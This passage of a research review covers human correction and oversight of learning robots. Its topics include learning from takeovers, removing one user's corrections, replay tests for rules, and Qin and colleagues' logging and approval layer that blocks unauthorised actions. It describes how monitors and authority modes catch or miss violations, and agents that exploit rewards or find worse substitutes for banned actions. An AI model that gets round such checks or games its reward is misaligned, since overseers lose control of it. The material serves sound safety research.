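Langlois and Everitt ran the algorithms in a grid world where the agent can drink whisky on its way to a goal. The whisky gives a small reward but makes most later actions random. When the executed actions were recorded, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learned to head for the whisky because they did not account for its effect on later actions. Empirical Sarsa and an evolution strategy learned to avoid it. According to the paper, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa would also have learned to avoid it if the intended actions had been recorded instead. Recording intended actions works only if the change to the action depends on what the policy does in the current state.

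Logging both actions and the active rule is safest, because engineers can then decide later which action the agent should learn from.

### Turning takeovers into training data

When a person takes control of a robot arm, robotics researchers have recently begun to use both the person's action and the robot's action just before it. The person's action is a good example, and the takeover suggests that the robot was doing something wrong. PreferenceFlow uses this information to steer a frozen policy, whereas the following methods use it to train the policy's weights.

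Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, train a large model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. They label the ten actions before each human takeover as undesirable and the person's own actions as desirable. Training raises the probability of desirable actions and lowers that of undesirable ones, relative to a saved copy of the model, and penalizes the new model for moving too far from that copy. Desirable actions count for more when the model's prediction is far from what the person did, and undesirable actions count for more when its prediction is close to the failed action.

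On four simulated tasks, this raised the average success rate from 40.5 to 48 percent. Imitating the corrections without using the failures gave 39 percent, slightly below the original model. On a real arm that had to fit a square part onto a stick, the results were:

| Condition | Original model | Imitating corrections | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar set-up | 65% | 65% | 85% |
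| Stick moved | 25% | 10% | 55% |
| Different tablecloth | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Different stick colour | 25% | 25% | 55% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the gain of four successes in the familiar set-up could be luck. Over all four conditions, successes rose from 25 to 45 out of 80, which is much harder to explain by chance.

The labels are crude. At the 20 actions per second used for the demonstrations, ten actions cover half a second. If the robot gripped the part badly three seconds before the person stepped in, the software would mark the wrong movements as bad. It would also mark good actions as bad if the person took over early out of caution.

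*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the robot's own experience to set how much each human takeover should count. The robot arm learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. Whenever a person overrides it, the software saves the person's action as preferred and the robot's proposal as rejected. Only the action the arm carried out goes into the ordinary value estimates. A second training term pulls the policy towards the preferred action and away from the rejected one.

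A learned gate between 0 and 1 sets the strength of that pull in each state. Its target is:

gate = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Q(person's action) − Q(robot's current action))))

If the person's action has a Q-value 2 higher than the robot's, the gate's target is 0.88. If the robot has since found an action that is better by 2, the target falls to 0.12. The person's advice therefore has less influence once the robot outperforms it, but this depends on Q-values that may be unreliable early in training. In states where nobody intervened, training pushes the gate towards zero.

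After training, the researchers tested the arm without human help. The table includes three of the five methods they compared it with:

| Method | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating corrections only | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning with corrections as extra data | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| Reinforcement learning plus a separate imitation policy | 100% | 46% | 66% |
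| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

Mo and colleagues describe their method as substantially better on both harder tasks. That is fair for the ball, but the sandbag results are effectively tied, at 68 percent against 66.

They then removed parts of the method on the bell task. Without the ordinary reward, success fell to 34 percent, so preferences alone were not enough. With the gate fixed at 0.5 in every state, success was 76 percent. Training the gate towards 0.5 at interventions and towards zero elsewhere gave 100 percent success, although the arm took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4. Most of the benefit on this task therefore seems to come from limiting the advice to the states where people gave it, rather than from comparing Q-values.

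In another test on the sandbag task, people who intervened moved the arm to a safe area without putting it back on course. Success fell from 68 to 52 percent with OHP-RL and from 66 to 30 percent with the method that imitates corrections through a separate policy. OHP-RL's smaller drop could matter in practice, because people in a hurry are more likely to pull an arm out of danger than to demonstrate the ideal movement.

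Frequent help can also hide how well the policy works alone. *UniIntervene++*, in which a learned agent handles most interventions, regularly withholds help and measures the robot's progress. If the robot passes several of these checks in a row, the unassisted periods get longer. Across five real tasks, success averaged 89.67 percent with a human-intervention rate of 0.77 percent. A system that relied on a human operator averaged 83.67 percent success with an intervention rate of 54.03 percent. The automated help needs a demonstration to follow and a program written for the task, so some of the human work is now done in advance.

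### Removing one person's corrections

In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) studied what happens when several people correct a robot in turn and one of them later wants their influence removed. They used imitation learning, but the problem applies to any robot that trains on corrections while people are using it.

They define success as producing the robot that would exist if that person had never taken part. This differs from training on everyone else's data, because the other people would have seen a different robot and corrected different mistakes. In a simulation with programmed users, the researchers could rerun the history without one user and compare the results. Three users each had four sessions with the robot, which trained for 200 steps after every session.

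When users took full control to correct the robot, deleting one user's data and replaying the remaining sessions in their original order produced the right robot, to within the random variation between training runs. Training on those sessions in one mixed batch did not. In the simulated delivery task, the error from mixed-batch training was just as large when the researchers had every user correct the original robot, so that no user's corrections could depend on another's. Most of the error came from losing the order of training, because the latest sessions normally have the most influence on the final policy.

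Nudges are harder to remove. If a user only pushes the robot's movement part of the way towards what they want, the recorded correction is a mixture:

recorded action = (1 − α) × robot's action + α × user's preferred action

Suppose Ana has taught the robot to move at 0.05 units per step, and Ben, who prefers 0.02, nudges it with a strength α of 0.3. The software records 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.041. Without Ana, the robot might have moved at 0.03, and the software would have recorded 0.027 after Ben's nudge. Ben's data therefore contain some of Ana's preference, which remains after the operator deletes everything Ana did.

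For nudges of moderate strength, none of the removal methods produced the target behavior. Recalculating each correction with the users' true preferences, which a real operator wouldn't know, removed part of the unwanted habit but left the robot's actions about as far from the target as before. Ana had also changed which situations Ben encountered, and no log can supply corrections for situations he never saw.

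An operator might simply stop taking corrections from someone and carry on training. In one test, a harmful user had taught the robot to go through a particular gap in a wall, and all the remaining users preferred the other gap. The table gives the robot's extra use of the harmful user's gap, compared with a robot that had never met that user:

| Rounds of further training | Old corrections kept | Old corrections deleted |
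|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.66 | +0.66 |
| 2 | +0.18 | +0.02 |
| 4 | +0.12 | 0.00 |
| 8 | +0.10 | +0.01 |

The habit persisted because the software stored old corrections and reused them in every later round. Deleting them was enough to remove the habit almost completely. Any operator can easily do this, although it worked here because the other users actively opposed the habit.

The evidence comes from small networks and perfectly consistent simulated users. One user's total influence was only 1.0 to 1.75 times the random variation between training runs, so the comparisons depend on averages over many runs. Real people change their minds and mix takeovers with nudges, which would probably make removal harder.

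Pathak and Krishna recommend logging the order of the training updates, their random seeds and who gave each correction. Once the replay is finished, the operator has to delete the log, because it contains the person's data, and any copies of the policy saved after that person's first session. A wish that someone may withdraw, such as a guest's dislike of milk, is simpler to keep as a rule outside the weights, with the affected actions marked in the log so that training can leave them out.

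## Checking that an adjustment did what the observer meant

A rule can work exactly as written and still do something the observer didn't want. To find out, the observer can compare the robot's behaviour with and without the rule in five steps:

1. Replay logged states through the base policy, once with the rule and once without it.
2. Count the states where the chosen action changes, and judge whether each change was intentional.
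3. Run full episodes with and without the rule.
4. Compare the task reward, and compare how often the robot does what the person complained about.
5. Watch the first live uses.

The robot doesn't move during a replay, so the first two steps are cheap and can't hurt anyone.

### Replaying old decisions

The stove rule stops the robot from lighting a burner, placing a pan or stirring while anyone is within a metre of the stove. Suppose the robot always takes its top-ranked action and has a log of 1,000 decisions from before the rule existed. On replay, the rule fires, meaning that it changes the chosen action, in 40 of them. The observer watches the video of all 40 and sorts them. The numbers in this table are invented:

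| What the observer finds | States | Intended? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone was within a metre of the stove | 30 | Yes |
| The detector mistook a coat on a chair for a person | 5 | No |
| The person was within a metre but behind a wall | 3 | No |
| A pan was starting to burn, and the rule stopped the robot from stirring it | 2 | No |
| The rule changed nothing | 960 | Not checked yet |

The rule makes an unwanted change in only 1 percent of all decisions, but a quarter of its interventions are wrong. The error rate among interventions is a better guide to whether the rule needs repair.

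The other 960 states may include cases where the rule should have fired. Suppose the observer watches a random 100 of them and finds two where the detector missed someone at the stove. That suggests about 19 misses in all, though with such a small sample the true number could be from a few to nearly 70. Sampling only the states where the robot was about to use the stove would be more efficient, since misses can occur only there.

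If a robot samples its actions, the observer can compare the action probabilities before and after the adjustment, adding up the absolute differences and halving the total. Comparing sampled actions would show hundreds of changes that the rule didn't cause, because with the breakfast probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, two draws from the same unaltered policy differ 63.5 percent of the time. A ban on fetching milk changes the four probabilities by 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, which total 1, so it shifts half of the probability in that state.

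### Running whole episodes

The log contains only states that the robot reached without the rule. To see which states it reaches with the rule, the observer has to run complete tasks from the same starting states with and without the rule, in a simulator if there is one.

Reward alone is a poor test of an adjustment, because a successful ban also removes any points the agent earned from the banned act, such as eating ghosts in Neufeld and colleagues' Pac-Man experiments. Counting complaints alone is also a poor test, because a robot that stands still would draw no complaints about lighting burners near people. The observer needs both measures, and should exclude any reward that came from the forbidden behaviour.

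Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, give a formula for accepting or rejecting an edit after this kind of comparison. Their program shortens policies written as decision trees, which choose an action by answering a series of yes-or-no questions. It removes some branches, runs the policy again and keeps the edit only if the average reward reaches a minimum:

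minimum = min(max(previous reward − Δ, Φ), Γ)

Δ is the largest loss allowed in one edit, and Φ is the lowest reward allowed across the whole series of edits. Γ is the original reward minus Δ, and it stops one unusually high score from making the next test too strict. Suppose the original reward is 200, Δ is 10 and Φ is 160. The first edit must score at least 190. If it scores 191, the next edit must score at least 181, but no edit may take the reward below 160. A household that keeps adding rules needs a limit like Φ, because each rule could pass its own test while the total loss keeps growing.

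Small losses are hard to measure. In one of Ringer and Tokic's tasks, landing a simulated spacecraft, average rewards ranged from about 140 to 240, with a spread of roughly 90 to 160 points around each average. If single episodes vary with a standard deviation of 100, comparing 100 episodes with the rule and 100 without gives a standard error of about 14, which is too large to reliably detect a loss of 10. Reducing the standard error to 5 takes 800 episodes of each kind. Running 1,600 episodes is practical in a simulator but not in a family's kitchen, where each episode is a breakfast, so tests there can only detect large effects.

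For the first live uses, someone should stand by the stop button, and the robot should signal when the rule has changed its action. Even if the first 30 interventions all look right, the rule could be wrong nearly 10 percent of the time, so the observer should keep checking the log.

### How a rule overrides the wrong thing

A detector's false positives tend to cluster around one place or time of day, such as the chair where someone hangs a coat. Missed detections leave no override in the log. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, simulated a robot with software that looked for violations while it worked. The software detected 73.5 percent of speeding cases but only 24.8 percent of cases where a person came too close, mainly because only one of the robot's four environment profiles, the one for spaces shared with people, switched on the proximity check. An observer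 who tested a proximity rule in that profile could find it reliable and then see it fail after someone switched the robot to another profile.

A rule that no longer serves its purpose still triggers as written, so no single log entry looks wrong. The observer has to look for indirect signs, such as people switching the rule off or doing the robot's job themselves. Krening (2018), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, found a version of this problem that lasts only seconds. The agent follows an instruction such as "right" for several steps and remembers it for every square it crosses. When each instruction lasted five steps, "down" and "right" were enough to guide the agent along the shortest route.

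Krening then had a program give instructions at random, in 20 percent of steps. The agent that followed each instruction for five steps did better at first but later earned less reward than one that followed it for a single step. It had kept following instructions after reaching squares beside a wall, and walked into the wall repeatedly. Software can search a log for cases where the same rule produces the same action many times in a row and the state doesn't change.

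A substitute can also be worse than the banned action. Suppose the robot can't stir the pan while someone is near, so it carries the hot pan past them to the table. The rule has worked as written, and the robot uses the stove near people less often. To catch this, the observer should list the replacement actions as well as the blocked ones, and count spills and near-collisions as well as stove use near people.

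A rule can also push the base policy into states that were not in its training, where each poor choice can lead to a state even less like those it was trained on. Suppose a robot has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake at each step and never recovers from one. It wastes 0.53 steps on average over 10 steps, and 1.97, nearly four times as many, over 20. If it recovered immediately, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2. A rule that often pushes the robot off course can therefore do much more damage in a long task than in a short one.

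In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja and colleagues describe an agent that played Overcooked-AI, a video game in which two players cook soup together. The agent had trained with simulated partners that imitated people. When a human partner passed ingredients across the counter, a strategy the agent didn't know, it froze for about 80 percent of the remaining game and the team scored zero, compared with 40 when the human copied the agent's own strategy.

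In this single demonstration, a partner rather than a rule caused the unfamiliar state, but it does show that an observer should look for a robot that freezes or repeats itself after an override. Replaying old states can't reveal this behavior because the log doesn't contain the new states. If it happens in full episodes, the observer can name a substitute action that keeps the robot in familiar states, or retrain the policy with the rule in place.

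### Testing rules mined from the policy

LEGIBLE, the system in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, applies a similar test to hundreds of rules automatically. It takes the rules from the policy's behaviour, extends them to related situations and measures whether enforcing them raises the reward.

The software runs a trained policy for 600 episodes and records every state and action. It then uses LIME, a technique for estimating which features of a state influenced a decision, and learns rules with a program that favours those features. Positive rules name an action the policy takes in certain states, while negative rules name an action it avoids, defined as the one with the lowest Q-value. The software keeps only rules that are at least 90 percent accurate and apply at least 1 percent of the time. In Pac-Man, for example, it found the negative rule "don't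 go north if there is a wall to the north".

The researchers then supply metamorphic relations, an idea from software testing, which specify how the output should change when the input changes in a particular way. If Pac-Man's surroundings rotate by 90 degrees, the correct move should rotate by 90 degrees too, so the rule about north produces matching rules for east, south and west. In the driving tasks, a rule about changing to the left lane produces one about the right lane. An observer could test the stove rule similarly by checking that it applies in the same way to two different people.

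At run time, LEGIBLE enforces each set of related rules and resolves conflicts as follows:

- If the positive rules that apply all name the same action, the agent takes it, even if a negative rule forbids it.
- If no positive rule applies, or they name different actions, the software removes the forbidden actions and takes the remaining one with the highest Q-value.
- If the negative rules forbid every action, the agent picks one at random.

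Overriding a ban or acting at random is acceptable in a video game but not in a kitchen.

The researchers compared the reward with and without each rule set, over 250 episodes in Pac-Man and 100 in driving. If the reward rose significantly, they concluded that the policy had a weakness, because it acted well in one situation but not in related ones. They found a weakness with 5 to 16 percent of the rule sets, depending on the task. At the significance level they used, up to 5 percent of useless rule sets could appear to raise the reward by chance, so the lowest of these results is weak evidence. Randomly generated rules of similar length did worse in eight of the eleven tasks but better in three driving tasks, where the chosen relations may have been a poor fit.

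LEGIBLE then combines the successful rule sets one at a time, keeping each one that raises the average reward further. The table compares the result with the original policies and with policies trained for twice as long:

| Task | Original policy | With rules | Trained twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, small level | 1,023.6 | 1,268.9 | 1,018.4 |
| Pac-Man, full-sized level | 1,590.5 | 2,013.6 | 1,552.4 |
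| Highway driving, "fast" version | 48.1 | 193.8 | 74.3 |
| Roundabout | 361.0 | 777.2 | 499.0 |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 12.7 | 11.7 |

These are averages over five trained policies. In most tasks the gains are far larger than the measurement error. This is strong evidence that a few enforced rules can improve a fixed policy in ways that more training did not. Keeping whatever scores highest favours lucky runs, so anyone who copies the method should test the final list on fresh episodes.

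LEGIBLE measures whether a rule helps the agent earn its original reward, but that reward may not reflect what a person wants. The rule "Stop fetching the milk" would fail the test if the robot earns reward for fetching milk. An observer can keep the method but judge each rule by how often the unwanted behaviour occurs, with a limit on how much reward the agent may lose.

### What people notice and what they can fix

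A person still has to decide whether to keep a rule, and people are often poor at noticing that a change has made an agent worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested this with 280 people. Participants watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava in a grid world, and they corrected its moves. The software then chose a new policy from a pre-trained set based on which agreed best with the corrections. This happened five times.

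One group received only a notice that the agent had changed, and the new policy took over automatically. The other three groups watched the old and new policies side by side and chose between them. One of these groups saw the board they had just corrected, another saw a random board, and the third saw the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

When the new policy was worse, people who saw the board with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7 percent of the time. Those who saw the board they had corrected chose correctly 42.0 percent of the time, worse than chance, even though the researchers had told them that updates could do harm. People in the second group were better at judging whether the agent had improved on the corrected board, and more likely to say that the demonstration helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent. People's satisfaction with a demonstration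 is therefore a poor measure of how well it informs them.

An observer who tests the stove rule only on the morning that prompted it could make the same mistake. The replay makes it easy to find the states where the rule has the most effect, and people should see those first. The study is only indirect evidence for this, because its updates replaced whole policies instead of adding a rule. The software also used an exact scoring formula, which a household wouldn't have, to find the most revealing board.

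Noticing a fault is easier than fixing it. In the main experiment of Paleja and colleagues, 50 people played Overcooked-AI with an agent, four times in each of two kitchens. There were ten people in each of five groups:

| Group | What happened between games |
|---|---|
| Editors | Changed the agent's decision tree through a graphical interface |
| Self-adjusting agent | The agent retrained for up to five minutes, and the person saw its new tree |
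| Viewers | Saw the tree but couldn't change it |
| No view | Played with the same agent as the viewers but never saw its tree |
| Neural network | Played with a different, fixed agent and saw nothing of its policy |

In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, the editors scored higher than the people who could only look at the tree, and the editors' scores improved significantly over the four games. Seeing the tree without being able to edit it brought no measurable benefit. In the kitchen where the players had to cooperate, no group improved significantly, and the editors' scores fell after the first game before partly recovering.

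The neural-network agent did best in the kitchen with forced cooperation, and in the kitchen with optional cooperation it beat every group except the editors. It also started with a stronger policy, averaging 295 in simulation in the optional-cooperation kitchen, against 171 for the tree. The experiment therefore shows only that editing didn't make up for a weaker starting policy, not that editing works worse than using a neural network.

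The editors began with trees that had only two or three possible endings. Even so, people's ratings of the interface averaged 58, with a standard deviation of 28, so some found it good and others could barely use it. People who already knew about decision trees improved more. Each group had ten people, and everyone in the study was between 18 and 32, so we can't infer much from the results about how an older relative would manage a long list of kitchen rules.

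Telling a robot what to do may be easier than editing its policy. Krening had 24 people, none of them experts in machine learning, teach two agents to rescue someone from a building with a radiation leak. One agent learned from praise and criticism through policy shaping. The other took the instructions "up", "down", "left" and "right". Each person taught both agents, with half the people starting with one and half with the other.

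People found the agent that took instructions less frustrating, clearer, quicker to respond and more intelligent than the one that took criticism. It also needed less training time and earned more reward, from about the same amount of human input. But the agents differed in more than the type of feedback. The one that took instructions obeyed immediately and kept going, while the other relied on software trained on film reviews to decide whether a spoken comment was positive. The study is good evidence that people prefer an agent that visibly obeys, but weaker evidence that instructions are better than criticism in general.

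Krening also reports that agents that followed advice only some of the time made people more frustrated and uncertain, because the agents seemed to ignore them. A robot that samples its actions can have the same effect on people when it is under a soft prohibition. If someone asks for less talking and the robot still talks occasionally, the robot should explain that the rule only makes talking less likely.

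### What to log and who may change a rule

To repeat these tests later, the observer needs a record of every decision, including those where no rule fired. One invented entry for the stove rule might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Time and sensor readings | 08:14:32; person 0.8 m from stove; reading 0.1 seconds old |
| Base preferences | Light burner 0.60, wait 0.40 |
| Rules that applied | Stove rule, version 3 |
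| Adjusted preferences | Light burner 0, wait 1 |
| Action chosen and action carried out | Wait; wait |
| Rule's author, reason and expiry | Parent; toddler in the kitchen; ends tonight |

The base preferences let the observer replay the decision with a different rule. The version number shows which wording was active, and the reason helps someone decide months later whether the rule is still needed. The log also records when people were at home and what they did there, so the household should decide who can read it and when to delete it.

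Qin and colleagues propose putting this record in a separate layer of software between the agent and the robot's motors. It logs what the agent proposed, what the software allowed, what happened during the action and every human intervention. The same layer gives people one or more of five kinds of authority:

- **Approval-required:** a person confirms each action before it starts.
- **Approval-on-escalation:** a person confirms only high-risk actions.
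- **Interrupt-enabled:** a person can pause or stop the robot at any time.
- **Takeover-enabled:** a person can control the robot directly.
- **Review-only:** a person inspects the record afterwards.

A new rule could at first require approval for each action it recommends, then move to interruption only after enough good results. These modes control actions, but a household also has to decide who may edit the rules. Qin and colleagues suggest that specialists write the rules, derive them from safety standards, and refine them using the log. In a home, anyone might add a temporary rule about noise, while only the owner could weaken a safety rule. New bans also need checking, since a careless one could stop the robot from turning off a burner.

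Qin and colleagues tested the proposal only in simulation, without human participants. The layer blocked 96.2 percent of unauthorised actions, but so did two simpler filters that checked actions only before they started. Unlike those filters, it could also catch problems during an action, and it detected 61.3 percent of them. That figure mostly reflects the researchers' settings, because the simulation detected each problem with a preset probability that averaged 60 percent.

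For the authority modes, the simulation generated human approvals at random, and the software blocked every high-risk request that lacked one. This confirms that the software works as programmed, but not that people would approve the right requests. The researchers used 240,000 logged decisions to check that no action had bypassed the layer. They didn't test whether an operator could use the log to find the cause of a fault.

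The layer itself can also fail. If it crashes, the design halts all actions, and Qin and colleagues accept that halting can cause failures when time is short. If a kitchen robot halts while a burner is lit, something else has to turn the burner off, such as a timer on the stove.
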